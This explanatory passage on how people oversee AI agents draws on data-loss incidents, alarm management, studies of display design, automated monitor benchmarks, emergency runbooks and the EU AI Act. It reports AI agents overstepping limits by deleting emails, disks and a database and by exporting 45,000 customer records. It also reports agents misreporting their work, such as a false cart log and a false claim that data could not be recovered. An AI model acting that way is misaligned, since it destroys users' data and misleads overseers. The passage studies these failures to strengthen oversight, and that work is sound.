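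Whether anyone can undo a finished action depends on what it left behind. The OpenClaw agent told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails, and people can usually restore emails from an archive, or from the trash for a while. Wang and colleagues count more than 200 emails as irreversibly deleted, but the comments in the screenshots also mention trashing, so many of the emails may have been recoverable. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire section of a user's disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

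PocketOS at first seemed to have lost three months of data, because Railway stored the backups in the volume that the agent deleted. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS could not have known that the harm was reversible. Eleven days before the incident, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume by hand with the same type of request. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent.

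Railway already kept a volume for 48 hours after someone deleted it on the website, but not after a program requested the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48-hour period would now apply to both. This gives people two days instead of nine seconds to catch this particular mistake, far more time than they could gain by watching more closely, although customers still suffer while their data is missing.

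Some harm cannot be undone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a refund can make up for an unwanted purchase, but nothing can take back a disclosure. An agent in Wang and colleagues' collection exported 45,000 customer records from a financial firm, and restoring a backup would not reverse that disclosure.

### When the agent can resume

Before restarting an agent, the overseer needs to find out what it has already done, preferably from the affected systems rather than the agent. Suppose the engineer kills the refund agent partway through refunding 60 customers. The agent's log shows 23 refunds, but the payment company's records show 24, because the company accepted the last request just before the agent stopped. If the agent resumes from its log, it will refund the 24th customer twice.

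*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes blind retry from reconciliation, which treats a request's outcome as unknown until the service confirms it. Some services recognise a repeated request and ignore it. But an agent restored to an earlier state may word the request slightly differently, and the service may treat it as new.

Resuming a paused run carries a similar risk. Khan found that LangGraph repeats whatever the interrupted step did before requesting approval, so an email sent just before the pause could go out again. Three of the other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it.

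*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should continue only if both its starting state and its next action are acceptable. Otherwise, it should stay halted or hand the decision to someone else. An error that is easy to reverse may justify another try, but an agent that keeps repeating a useless step probably needs a new plan. By this standard, before restarting the refund agent, the engineer needs to know both the correct number of refunds and why the agent chose the wrong customers, because it will choose them again if the cause isn't fixed.

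The OpenClaw agent apologised to Yue and said it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. The rule may outlast the next compaction, but the agent still has to read and obey it. Removing its permission to change the inbox would be much safer. The agent could still read emails and make suggestions, which was all Yue had asked for.

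## Displays and alarms

Even with a working stop button, an overseer has to notice that an agent needs stopping. Alarms and displays are meant to help overseers notice sooner. But multiple alarms divide an overseer's attention, and a display that makes an agent's work easier to follow can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Alarm floods

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, caused damage that cost about £48 million to repair. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated it. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, reports that after lightning upset the plant, alarms went off for several hours at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to notice that liquid was building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last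 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only passed on information, so the ones that mattered for safety didn't stand out.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other problems besides the number of alarms, including a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. HSE recommended that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The same applies to the online shop's live database. An alarm may help the engineer catch a bad deletion, but narrow permissions and a separate backup protect the orders even if the engineer misses it.

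The explosion led to new guidance on alarms. In 1999, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published a guide with HSE's support. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Human Factors 101, the guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In the last 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, the rate was about 125 alarms per ten minutes for each of the two operators. *Lead process safety metrics*, from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

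Alarm users wrote the EEMUA guide, so its limits reflect what the industry thinks operators can handle. They may not suit AI agents exactly, but they are a useful check. The monitor in the earlier example of rare events raised 209 alerts for 10,000 agent actions. If a company's agents took those actions in an eight-hour day, the overseer would get an alert every 2.3 minutes on average, more than four times the recommended rate.

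HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets two further conditions for each individual alarm. It should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. An alert that a coding agent has "behaved unusually" fails the first condition unless the overseer knows what to do. An alert at the start of the nine-second PocketOS deletion would have failed the second.

### Ranking, grouping and suppressing alarms

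The usual remedies for a flood of alarms are to rank them by priority, combine related ones and suppress those that aren't useful, but each remedy can hide an important alarm.

*Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, lists a typical target of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. If the shop's monitor ranked its 209 alerts this way, about ten would be high priority. Those ten would include all nine harmful actions if the ranking were perfect, but only about 0.5 on average if it were unrelated to harm, and the overseer would probably ignore the other harmful actions. A monitor that ranks alerts by type of action could easily get this wrong, for example by putting the deletion of a temporary file above a small change to the payment settings.

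Grouping combines several signals into one. *Principles for alarm systems design* describes aggregated alarms, which can show the state of a whole system more precisely than any single alarm. For example, if an agent loses its database connection and 40 queries fail as a result, one alarm about the connection is more useful than 40 about the queries. But grouping can discard information that the operator needs. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* gives the example of an alarm that reads "Oxygen in flue high/low", which doesn't show which condition has occurred, even though the two require different responses. And if a group's alarm is already active, a new fault in that group may not make it sound again.

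Suppression works best on alarms that repeat without adding new information. *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The recommended limit for all alarms combined is one every ten minutes, or 1,008 a week, so that one alarm nearly reached it. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average rate fell by 26% from one a minute, which was still more than seven times the limit.

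People also dismiss warnings themselves, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they discounted a high temperature reading. Software that silences an agent's repeated alerts can likewise hide an important warning if the tenth "deleting files" alert concerns different files from the first nine. Suppression is safer if it expires and if it is lifted whenever the agent acts on something new.

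Some alarms should remain visible whatever happens to the others. *Principles for alarm systems design* calls these key alarms and presents them so that they stay usable during an overload. For an agent, they might cover payments, disclosures and deletions without a backup. Key alarms matter because, according to *Alarm handling*, as few as ten alarms a minute will lead operators to abandon the alarm list in an emergency.

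### Matching the display to the error

An alarm that attracts attention well may do little to help operators find the cause of a fault. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* divides alarm handling into six stages: observing, accepting, analysing, investigating, correcting and monitoring. Operators need different information at different stages, and some of these needs may conflict. For instance, they need a brief signal to notice a fault but detail to investigate it.

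An overview of all agents should help against cognitive lockup, because overseers can't switch to a problem they don't know about. The tool that Long and colleagues tested made developers feel better informed about their parallel agents. But an overview would have been little help to the people in Meij's experiment, who saw the second fire and still finished dealing with the first. The overview should therefore also show how long each problem can wait, with a pause button beside each one.

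To reduce fixation, the display should keep evidence separate from the agent's interpretation. At Milford Haven, the valve's real position differed from the one the control system showed, and agents produce similar mismatches. In a test described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the browser showed two. An overseer is more likely to catch such an error if the display puts the cart next to the agent's account of it.

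Displaying signs of uncertainty should counter misplaced trust, but only if they distinguish between requirements the agent met, requirements it failed, and requirements nobody could check. An empty warning area may mean that a check found no problems or that there was no check. The display also needs to base its signs of uncertainty on something other than the agent's tone, since agents can sound confident when they are wrong.

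### Three studies of how people review an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested some of these ideas in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI or reviewed its work. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its normal display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with this display. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive,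 and many looked mainly at the final result.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. The *citation* display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. In a task about museum membership prices, for example, the agent assumed that the buyer didn't want to include guests. Participants could still open the full log.

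| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

*(For some tasks, "insufficient information to confirm" also counted as a right verdict.)*

Participants were most accurate with the specification display, but each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. They also took over two minutes longer with it than with the other displays, and went back to the full log more often. The extra time might also have improved their accuracy.

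Six participants who accepted wrong answers wrote or said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a sensible sequence of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly. An agent that searches the right website but reads the wrong price produces the same flowchart as one that reads the right price.

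For the third study, the researchers combined the specification display with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the agent's existing one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

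| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time for a verdict | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

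*(The counts follow from the published percentages and averages.)*

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the existing one. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the existing display. Participants caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the time saving is uncertain.

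The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, people were about as confident when they missed a wrong answer as when they caught one, but with the new display they were more confident when they missed one. The interval for the increase in confidence after a miss only just excludes zero, and there were only 11 misses per display. Still, a manager who looked only at speed and confidence would conclude that oversight had improved, even though people missed the same number of wrong answers with both displays.

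The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The new display made evidence easier to reach, but it also presented the agent's interpretation as if someone had checked it. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the tick.

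Better displays may still improve accuracy in other settings. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which probably reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. People are unlikely to do that in everyday work, where a shortcut to the evidence could matter more. But they might also read the ticks and check nothing further. Hossain and colleagues found that approval screens with more information reduced unsafe approvals, and the facts on those screens were always correct. The new display would be worth testing with ticks from an independent check, to separate the effect of the layout from that of the agent's mistakes.

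### Finding the choices worth reviewing

A list of assumptions helps only if it contains the ones that matter. In the studies above, people wrote the lists by hand. Over a run of several hours, software would have to find the agent's important choices among thousands of steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, a three-part test of whether automated monitors can do this in software projects.

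- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description doesn't settle, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** changes five documented behaviours in a project without causing any existing test to fail. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might start to count answers with a similar meaning.
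- **FeedbackTrace** uses 100 real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the choice that needed checking.

The researchers tested eight AI models as monitors. In one condition the models read the original material, and in another they read an "evidence-grounded behaviour graph", which groups what was asked, what the agent did and what came back, and links each item to its source. Ordinary software builds the graph without a language model, so no AI interprets the evidence before the monitor reads it. This is a practical way to keep evidence separate from the agent's account.

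On the real sessions, the graph improved seven of the eight models' scores for identifying the right choice. The scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 with the original material and from 0.28 to 0.52 with the graph. All eight models also scored higher on locating the evidence when they had the graph. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.48 to 0.60. Even so, an overseer who reviewed only the choices these monitors flagged would miss many important ones.

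All these scores are for AI monitors. People checked the answer key and agreed on 93 of the 100 real sessions, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether people make better decisions when they see a monitor's findings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they do. The real sessions also cover only choices that a user noticed and objected to, so a monitor could do well on them and still miss the kinds of choices that users don't notice.

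### When should an alert interrupt?

Many overseers are doing something else when an agent needs them. The display that Chang and colleagues tested roughly halved the errors left in a spreadsheet, and it used a graded alert for this situation. An AI model compared screenshots from before and after each of the agent's actions. A small window stayed green while the work went well, turned yellow after more than three consecutive errors, and turned orange after more than six. After more than eight, it turned red and the software paused the agent.

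The experiment also included a plain window that showed text summaries but never changed colour. With this window, an average of 2.32 errors remained, about as many as with the chat window. One participant said the constant colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and read at the same time. Keeping a window always visible is therefore not enough, and one whose colour never changes may reassure people for no reason.

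The colours can't easily explain the result, though most participants credited them. The agent's two deliberate errors per column were too few to turn the window yellow, and the checking model might have accepted a wrong value if it was what the agent meant to type. The graded display also had features the plain window lacked, including screenshots and a replay of the agent's recent actions when the user returned, and these may have done more to reveal the errors. The experiment tested all the features together, so it supports the combination but doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

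Some people want even less from an alert. One participant found the full display distracting and asked for a simple colour cue on demand. The agent users Pu and colleagues interviewed wanted no pop-ups while they waited. An early version of the researchers' tool, Sidecar, showed cards that appeared and disappeared, which drew too much attention. The final version is a permanent panel beside the agent's chat that users can ignore. It lists choices the agent has made without instructions, with the evidence for each.

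In a study, 16 participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they used Sidecar and 35% when they didn't. With Sidecar, they also noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the agent's work. The study measured attention and experience, so it can't show whether people caught more of the agent's errors.

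A quiet panel suits a choice that the user can review in ten minutes, but not a payment that will go out in two. An alert can wait if the overseer will next look at the panel in time to deal with the problem. Suppose the engineer at the online shop looks every ten minutes and needs five to deal with a problem. A fault that will do harm in 20 minutes can wait, but one that will do harm in 12 should interrupt the engineer if the harm is likely or serious enough to justify breaking their concentration.

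An automatic pause makes many alerts less urgent. If software pauses the refund agent before it pays anyone, the engineer can finish a sentence or a test before looking. Earlier research that Pu and colleagues cite found that interruptions do the least damage at natural breaks like these. However, the agent does no work while paused, and a pause that nobody notices can waste hours. A paused agent should therefore stay prominent on the display, with a louder reminder if the delay starts to matter.

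### A proposed display for five agents

The following design is an untested proposal based on this evidence. It assumes the engineer at the online shop supervises five agents, as in the earlier fan-out example. Each agent has one row and a pause button. The row shows the agent's report, the result of a check that doesn't rely on that report, and the next step that would be hard to undo. Rows with the least time left before that step move to the top.

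At 10:02, the display looks like this.

| Agent | Agent's report | Independent check | Next step that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Ready to tell 60 customers about refunds | Uses the refund agent's list | Sending emails, due 10:10. **Paused** |
| Refunds | 60 customers were charged twice | 46 were charged twice, 14 once | First payment, due 10:15. **Paused** |
| Supplier invoices | Totals match | Not checked | Report to the auditor, due 14:00 |
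| Checkout fix | All tests pass | Tests pass, renewals not tested | None until release |
| Product pages | 30 of 80 pages updated | 30 pages changed, old versions saved | None |

The engineer is working on the checkout fix. The refund agent has just finished its list, and a separate program has checked it against the payment company's records. The program found 14 customers with only one charge, so it paused the refund agent. It also paused the email agent, which would have promised refunds to the 60 people on the list. Both agents are in a safe state, since neither has paid or written to anyone.

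The display makes one sound and shows one alarm for the two agents with the same fault, so the overseer isn't interrupted twice. It keeps both rows visible so that the email agent, which has the earlier deadline, isn't hidden. The invoice agent's missing check makes no sound because it can wait until the afternoon. It appears in grey because green is reserved for work that has passed an independent check, so that unexamined work doesn't look safe.

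The engineer opens the refund row. The agent's explanation is that the checkout page charged all 60 customers twice. The payment records for the 14 disputed cases appear beside it. They show two attempts in each case, and the bank declined the second every time. The agent had counted attempts as charges. If the explanation had appeared alone, the engineer might have accepted it, since the other 46 cases fit it.

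The engineer corrects the instruction so that only completed charges count, and has the agent rebuild the list. The program repeats the comparison, and this time all 46 remaining customers match. The engineer restarts the refund agent first and keeps the email agent paused until it has the new list. If both restarted at once, the email agent could still send 14 false promises.

The design depends heavily on the column of independent checks. Payment records make refunds easy to check, but there may be no similar record for checking a product description's accuracy. Building a check for each task takes work, and the checks will sometimes be wrong. If they needlessly pause agents several times an hour, the shop will have another alarm flood despite the better layout, and the engineer will probably start restarting agents without looking.

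A fair test would have overseers do their own ordinary work while watching five agents, with faults in a few runs and false alarms in others. Researchers could compare this display with one that shows only the agents' reports. They should count the harmful actions people let through and the good work they stopped. They should also record time and confidence, but on those measures alone, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display would have looked like a success.

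## Procedures and training

A display can alert an overseer to a problem, but the overseer still has to know what to do next. Nuclear plants faced this problem after Three Mile Island. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps in their emergency procedures to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave them little help if the equipment they needed was broken.

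### Restoring functions before finding the cause

IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) calls the older procedures event-oriented. Each covered a single event from the plant's safety analysis. Operators compared their readings with the list of events, chose the one that seemed to fit and followed the procedure for it. If two things failed at once, there might be no matching procedure, and if operators chose the wrong event, they followed the wrong steps.

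With the newer procedures, usually called symptom-based, operators check a few vital functions, such as shutting down the nuclear reaction and removing heat, and restore any that are failing before they find the cause. The first action doesn't have to be the best response to the fault, because its purpose is to protect the function until operators know enough to choose a better response.

This is safer because many different faults can threaten the same function, and one action often protects it against most of them. Suppose orders are vanishing from the online shop's live database. The agent, a colleague's script, or a thief with a stolen key may be deleting them. An engineer who blames the agent and kills it will lose more orders if the script is responsible. Making the orders table read-only stops both the agent and the script and at least slows the thief. It also prevents the shop from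 taking new orders, so it isn't the ideal response to any of the three, but it works before anyone knows which one is deleting the orders.

Symptom-based procedures can also help operators catch a mistaken belief. In a procedure that American plants later used for cutting back emergency cooling water, operators check whether the reactor's pressure is stable or rising. If it isn't, they go back to the procedure for a loss of coolant. The pressure at Three Mile Island was low when the operators cut the flow, so a check like this might have made them reconsider, whatever they believed about the valve.

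Different accidents can produce similar symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that this can lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. For example, if orders are missing from an engineer's screen only because a search filter is broken, making the orders table read-only halts sales unnecessarily.

Some plants therefore use both kinds of procedure. In *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe two tracks at the Point Lepreau plant in Canada, one for faults whose cause operators recognise and one based on critical safety readings. The IAEA recommends that restoring a threatened function take priority over every other procedure.

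Plants also had trouble putting the new procedures into practice. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, the US nuclear regulator began auditing the procedures in 1984 and warned the industry two years later that many plants seemed to be developing or implementing them poorly. A later IAEA safety guide says that people who didn't write a procedure should check it, and that plants should test it again after any change. The online shop could ask a second engineer to try the instructions on a copy of the database, and repeat the test whenever the agent gets new permissions.

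### When the written procedure didn't fit

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested whether operators who can act safely without a diagnosis need only follow the steps of a procedure. The researchers videotaped 22 crews at two American nuclear plants in realistic control-room simulators and analysed 38 runs. Half the crews worked shifts, and the other half were administrative staff renewing their licences. Most crews had four or five members.

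Crews faced two kinds of emergency, each in two versions. In the first, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure cooling system. The leak eventually released radiation inside the reactor building, which made it look like an ordinary leak there. In the second, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. While crews dealt with this, a relief valve failed to close fully, although its indicator showed it as closed. Much the same fault had misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

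| Emergency | Where the procedure fell short | What crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak, version 1 | A step asked crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how | 8 of 11 reached a specific explanation that fitted the evidence |
| Coolant leak, version 2 | Eight of nine crews couldn't reach the right procedure by following the rules for moving between procedures | All nine traced the problem to the low-pressure system |
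| Loss of cooling, version 1 | Nothing covered the leaking valve, and a vague caution left the use of emergency water to the crew's judgement | Most found the leak, but most waited for a more explicit trigger before adding water |
| Loss of cooling, version 2 | Some steps would have undone the crew's own recovery of the water supply | Most recognised these steps and skipped them |

The second version of the leak shows why a complete procedure is so hard to write. Instructions for this type of leak existed, and a step that checked for radiation in a neighbouring building would have led crews to them. But six crews reached that step before the radiation appeared, and the rules gave them no reason to go back. Another two were sent to a different procedure before they reached the step. Two crews also went back and forth between two procedures and had to work out how to leave the loop themselves.

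Crews often made progress by noticing that something they expected was missing. Five of the nine realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing coolant quickly but the pressure and humidity in the building around it were too low. Their procedures did not include a step for making that comparison.

In each emergency, at least one crew (about 10%) failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues report that the plant still always remained safe, because the procedures would eventually have led these crews to protect the core. The procedures therefore protected the plant when a crew's reasoning failed, although crews still needed reasoning to help them where the procedures didn't fit. This protection was also slow. In the first version of the cooling emergency, a crew that only followed the procedures would have let the water level in the reactor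 vessel fall below 40% before it had to act.

The researchers designed these emergencies to strain the procedures, so the study can't show how often real emergencies do. It also had no comparison group working without procedures. The researchers may have missed some silent reasoning, because they inferred what crews were thinking from what the crews said and did.

### What this means for agent runbooks

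Software teams call their written emergency instructions runbooks. A runbook for AI agents will probably have more gaps than a nuclear plant's emergency procedures, because the plant does one job and an agent may get a new one every hour. No author can list everything that could go wrong when an agent is told to "fix the double charges".

Listing what the agent could damage is more realistic, because that depends on its permissions. If the shop's agents can change orders, pay refunds and email customers, the runbook needs instructions for protecting orders and holding payments and emails. The engineer can use them whether the agent has misread its task or obeyed a planted note. The list will still be incomplete if a key gives an agent wider access than anyone realised, as happened at PocketOS.

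The cooling emergency shows the risk of vague triggers. The caution said crews might need emergency water "if conditions degrade", and most crews didn't recognise that this let them decide for themselves. "Pause the agent if it behaves strangely" has the same weakness. "Pause the agent if it prepares to delete more than 100 orders" is easier to act on, and an overseer who follows it doesn't have to justify the stop if it proves needless. The runbook should also say that overseers may pause for reasons it doesn't list.

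Returning to normal work can be risky too. Suppose the engineer restores the lost orders and then goes back to the usual release instructions, which include running the clean-up job that deleted them. An engineer who knows the reason for each step is more likely to notice that the job could delete the orders again. The IAEA recommends explaining the basis for procedures in writing, to help both the people who use them and those who later revise them. A runbook could explain each step in one sentence.

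### Crisis checklists in the operating theatre

The best-known trial of emergency checklists is *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013). It tested 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals in 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding and cardiac arrest. Each team handled about half of its crises with a set of checklists and the rest from memory, in a randomly assigned order.

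Teams missed 23% of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. This is strong evidence that trained people forget steps under pressure and that a written list helps.

But the trial can't show whether checklists help with novel faults, because the checklists covered the crises the teams faced. It also mainly measured whether teams carried out recommended steps, many of which were on the lists. Without a matching checklist, a team might lose time following the nearest one, or do no better than from memory. The result therefore supports a short checklist for the first minutes of an agent anomaly, when the steps are much the same whatever the cause. It offers less support for a checklist meant to find the cause.

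### Practising with real failures

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) examined whether experiencing failures makes people check automation more carefully. The 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid sometimes failed for one group, while the other group only heard that it could fail.

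Participants generally looked at too little information to verify the aid's advice, but those who had experienced failures checked more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. But the training didn't reliably prevent people from following wrong advice. The experiment was small and doesn't show whether experience with one kind of failure helps people catch another. For example, an engineer who has practised catching wrong deletions may still overlook refunds that an agent never sent.

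The finding suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for experience. Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes, which is roughly what the second group heard.

People can also practise an emergency many times and still handle it badly when it surprises them. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies covered in their regular training, including an aerodynamic stall and an engine failure. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the form used in training and in a less predictable form.

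The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The researchers suggest that predictable training had taught pilots to carry out a response without much practice in recognising when they needed it. The study examined only existing training, so the recommendation to train with surprises is an inference. If practised skills transfer this poorly to a new version of a familiar fault, they may transfer even less well to an unfamiliar one.

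Roth and colleagues suggest that operators might handle unfamiliar faults better if training taught them how the plant works, which goals matter most and the reasons for the steps in the procedures. They also suggest practice in telling the effects of operators' own actions from those of a fault. In the cooling emergency, both the crews' deliberate cooling and the leaking valve lowered the pressure, and some crews at first attributed the whole drop to the cooling. The researchers didn't test this training either.

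The engineer at the shop may face the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has permission to remove 46 duplicate orders, and the table shrinks by 60 rows. The permitted deletion explains some of the change, so the engineer could easily assume that it explains all of it.

*unexplained loss = total loss − loss from known actions = 60 − 46 = 14 orders*

A drill could simulate a loss like this on a copy of the shop's database, without warning, on an ordinary afternoon. The fault should change each time, and some should look alarming but have a harmless cause, so that engineers don't learn to treat every surprise as a disaster. Someone should record how long the engineer took to pause the agent and whether any orders would have been lost.

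### A short procedure for an agent anomaly

This evidence supports a procedure short enough to keep beside the screen:

1. **Pause.** Stop the agent through a channel that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Pause other agents that are using its results.
2. **Protect what cannot be restored.** Hold payments and messages that haven't gone out. Block the agent's access and save a separate copy of the data without overwriting an older backup.
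3. **Check the state independently.** Look at the database, the payment records or the sent mail. Don't rely on the agent's summary.
4. **Diagnose.** Choose an explanation, test it, and drop it if the evidence goes against it. Restart the agent only after dealing with the cause.

| Step | Main support | What is untested with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The calculation for pausing before investigating, and the losses at Knight Capital while staff searched for the cause | Whether overseers with this instruction pause sooner, and how often they pause needlessly |
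| Protect | Nuclear procedures that restore vital functions before diagnosis | Whether overseers can identify what needs protecting in an unfamiliar task |
| Check | The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island, and the Replit agent's false claim that its user couldn't recover the data | Whether the check leads people to better decisions, and how long it takes |
| Diagnose | The anaesthetists who tested their explanations, and the nuclear crews who noticed missing signs | Whether people do this well when an agent is offering explanations |

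In this order, a wrong diagnosis costs time but shouldn't cost any more orders.

The first step has an exception for tasks that are dangerous to stop halfway, such as moving data between databases. Listing these tasks in advance helps, because few people will recognise one in ten seconds. The procedure is too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

The second step doesn't include repairing the data. The repair should wait until after the third step, when the engineer knows what is missing.

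People may be tempted to skip the third step when the agent's tests pass. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. A test the agent wrote or edited may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, so it is not an independent check. If the agent's code treats two payment attempts as two charges, its test probably will too.

During the fourth step, the engineer should keep watching whatever the second step was meant to protect. If orders are still disappearing after the pause, the agent was not the only cause, or the pause didn't work. Either way, the engineer should go back to the second step.

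No experiment has shown that overseers who follow these four steps do better than those who use their own judgement. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that there is little research on how people oversee agents in real work. Researchers could start by giving half the overseers the procedure and the other half no instructions, then planting several faults without warning, including some that the procedure doesn't fit. Otherwise the test would have the same main limitation as the surgical trial.

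### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A stop button that leaves a payment half finished would arguably not meet this requirement.

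The system must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The article doesn't specify how, and a written warning might satisfy its wording, but the experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that experience of real failures would change behaviour more. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

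These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it serves certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The agent that repairs the shop's checkout page would probably not count as high-risk, even though it can destroy the shop's records. If the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply.

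The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed purposes and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies planning for compliance should check the current consolidated text.

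## Teams and second opinions

In the last step of the anomaly procedure, the engineer is supposed to drop an explanation when the evidence goes against it, which is hard to do alone. A colleague may immediately notice a problem that the engineer has spent an hour explaining away. But a colleague can also make the same mistake, or check less carefully because someone else is already checking.

### What a newcomer can notice

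The best evidence that fresh observers help comes from nuclear control-room simulators. In the 1980s David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies involving 23 experienced crews. The psychologist James Reason reports in *Human Error* (1990) that the crews noticed about half of their own mistakes in carrying out a plan but none of their misdiagnoses, which only people from outside the crew discovered. Woods and colleagues later concluded that a team or a person usually needs someone with a fresh point of view to break out of a fixation.

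Newcomers have no stake in the first explanation because they haven't announced it or acted on it. They also see all the evidence at once, whereas people who were there from the start saw the misleading signs first and fitted the later ones to them. And because newcomers have to catch up, they can ask basic questions that would seem odd from anyone else. If a second engineer at the online shop asks "How do we know these orders are duplicates?", the first has to produce the evidence or notice that there isn't any.

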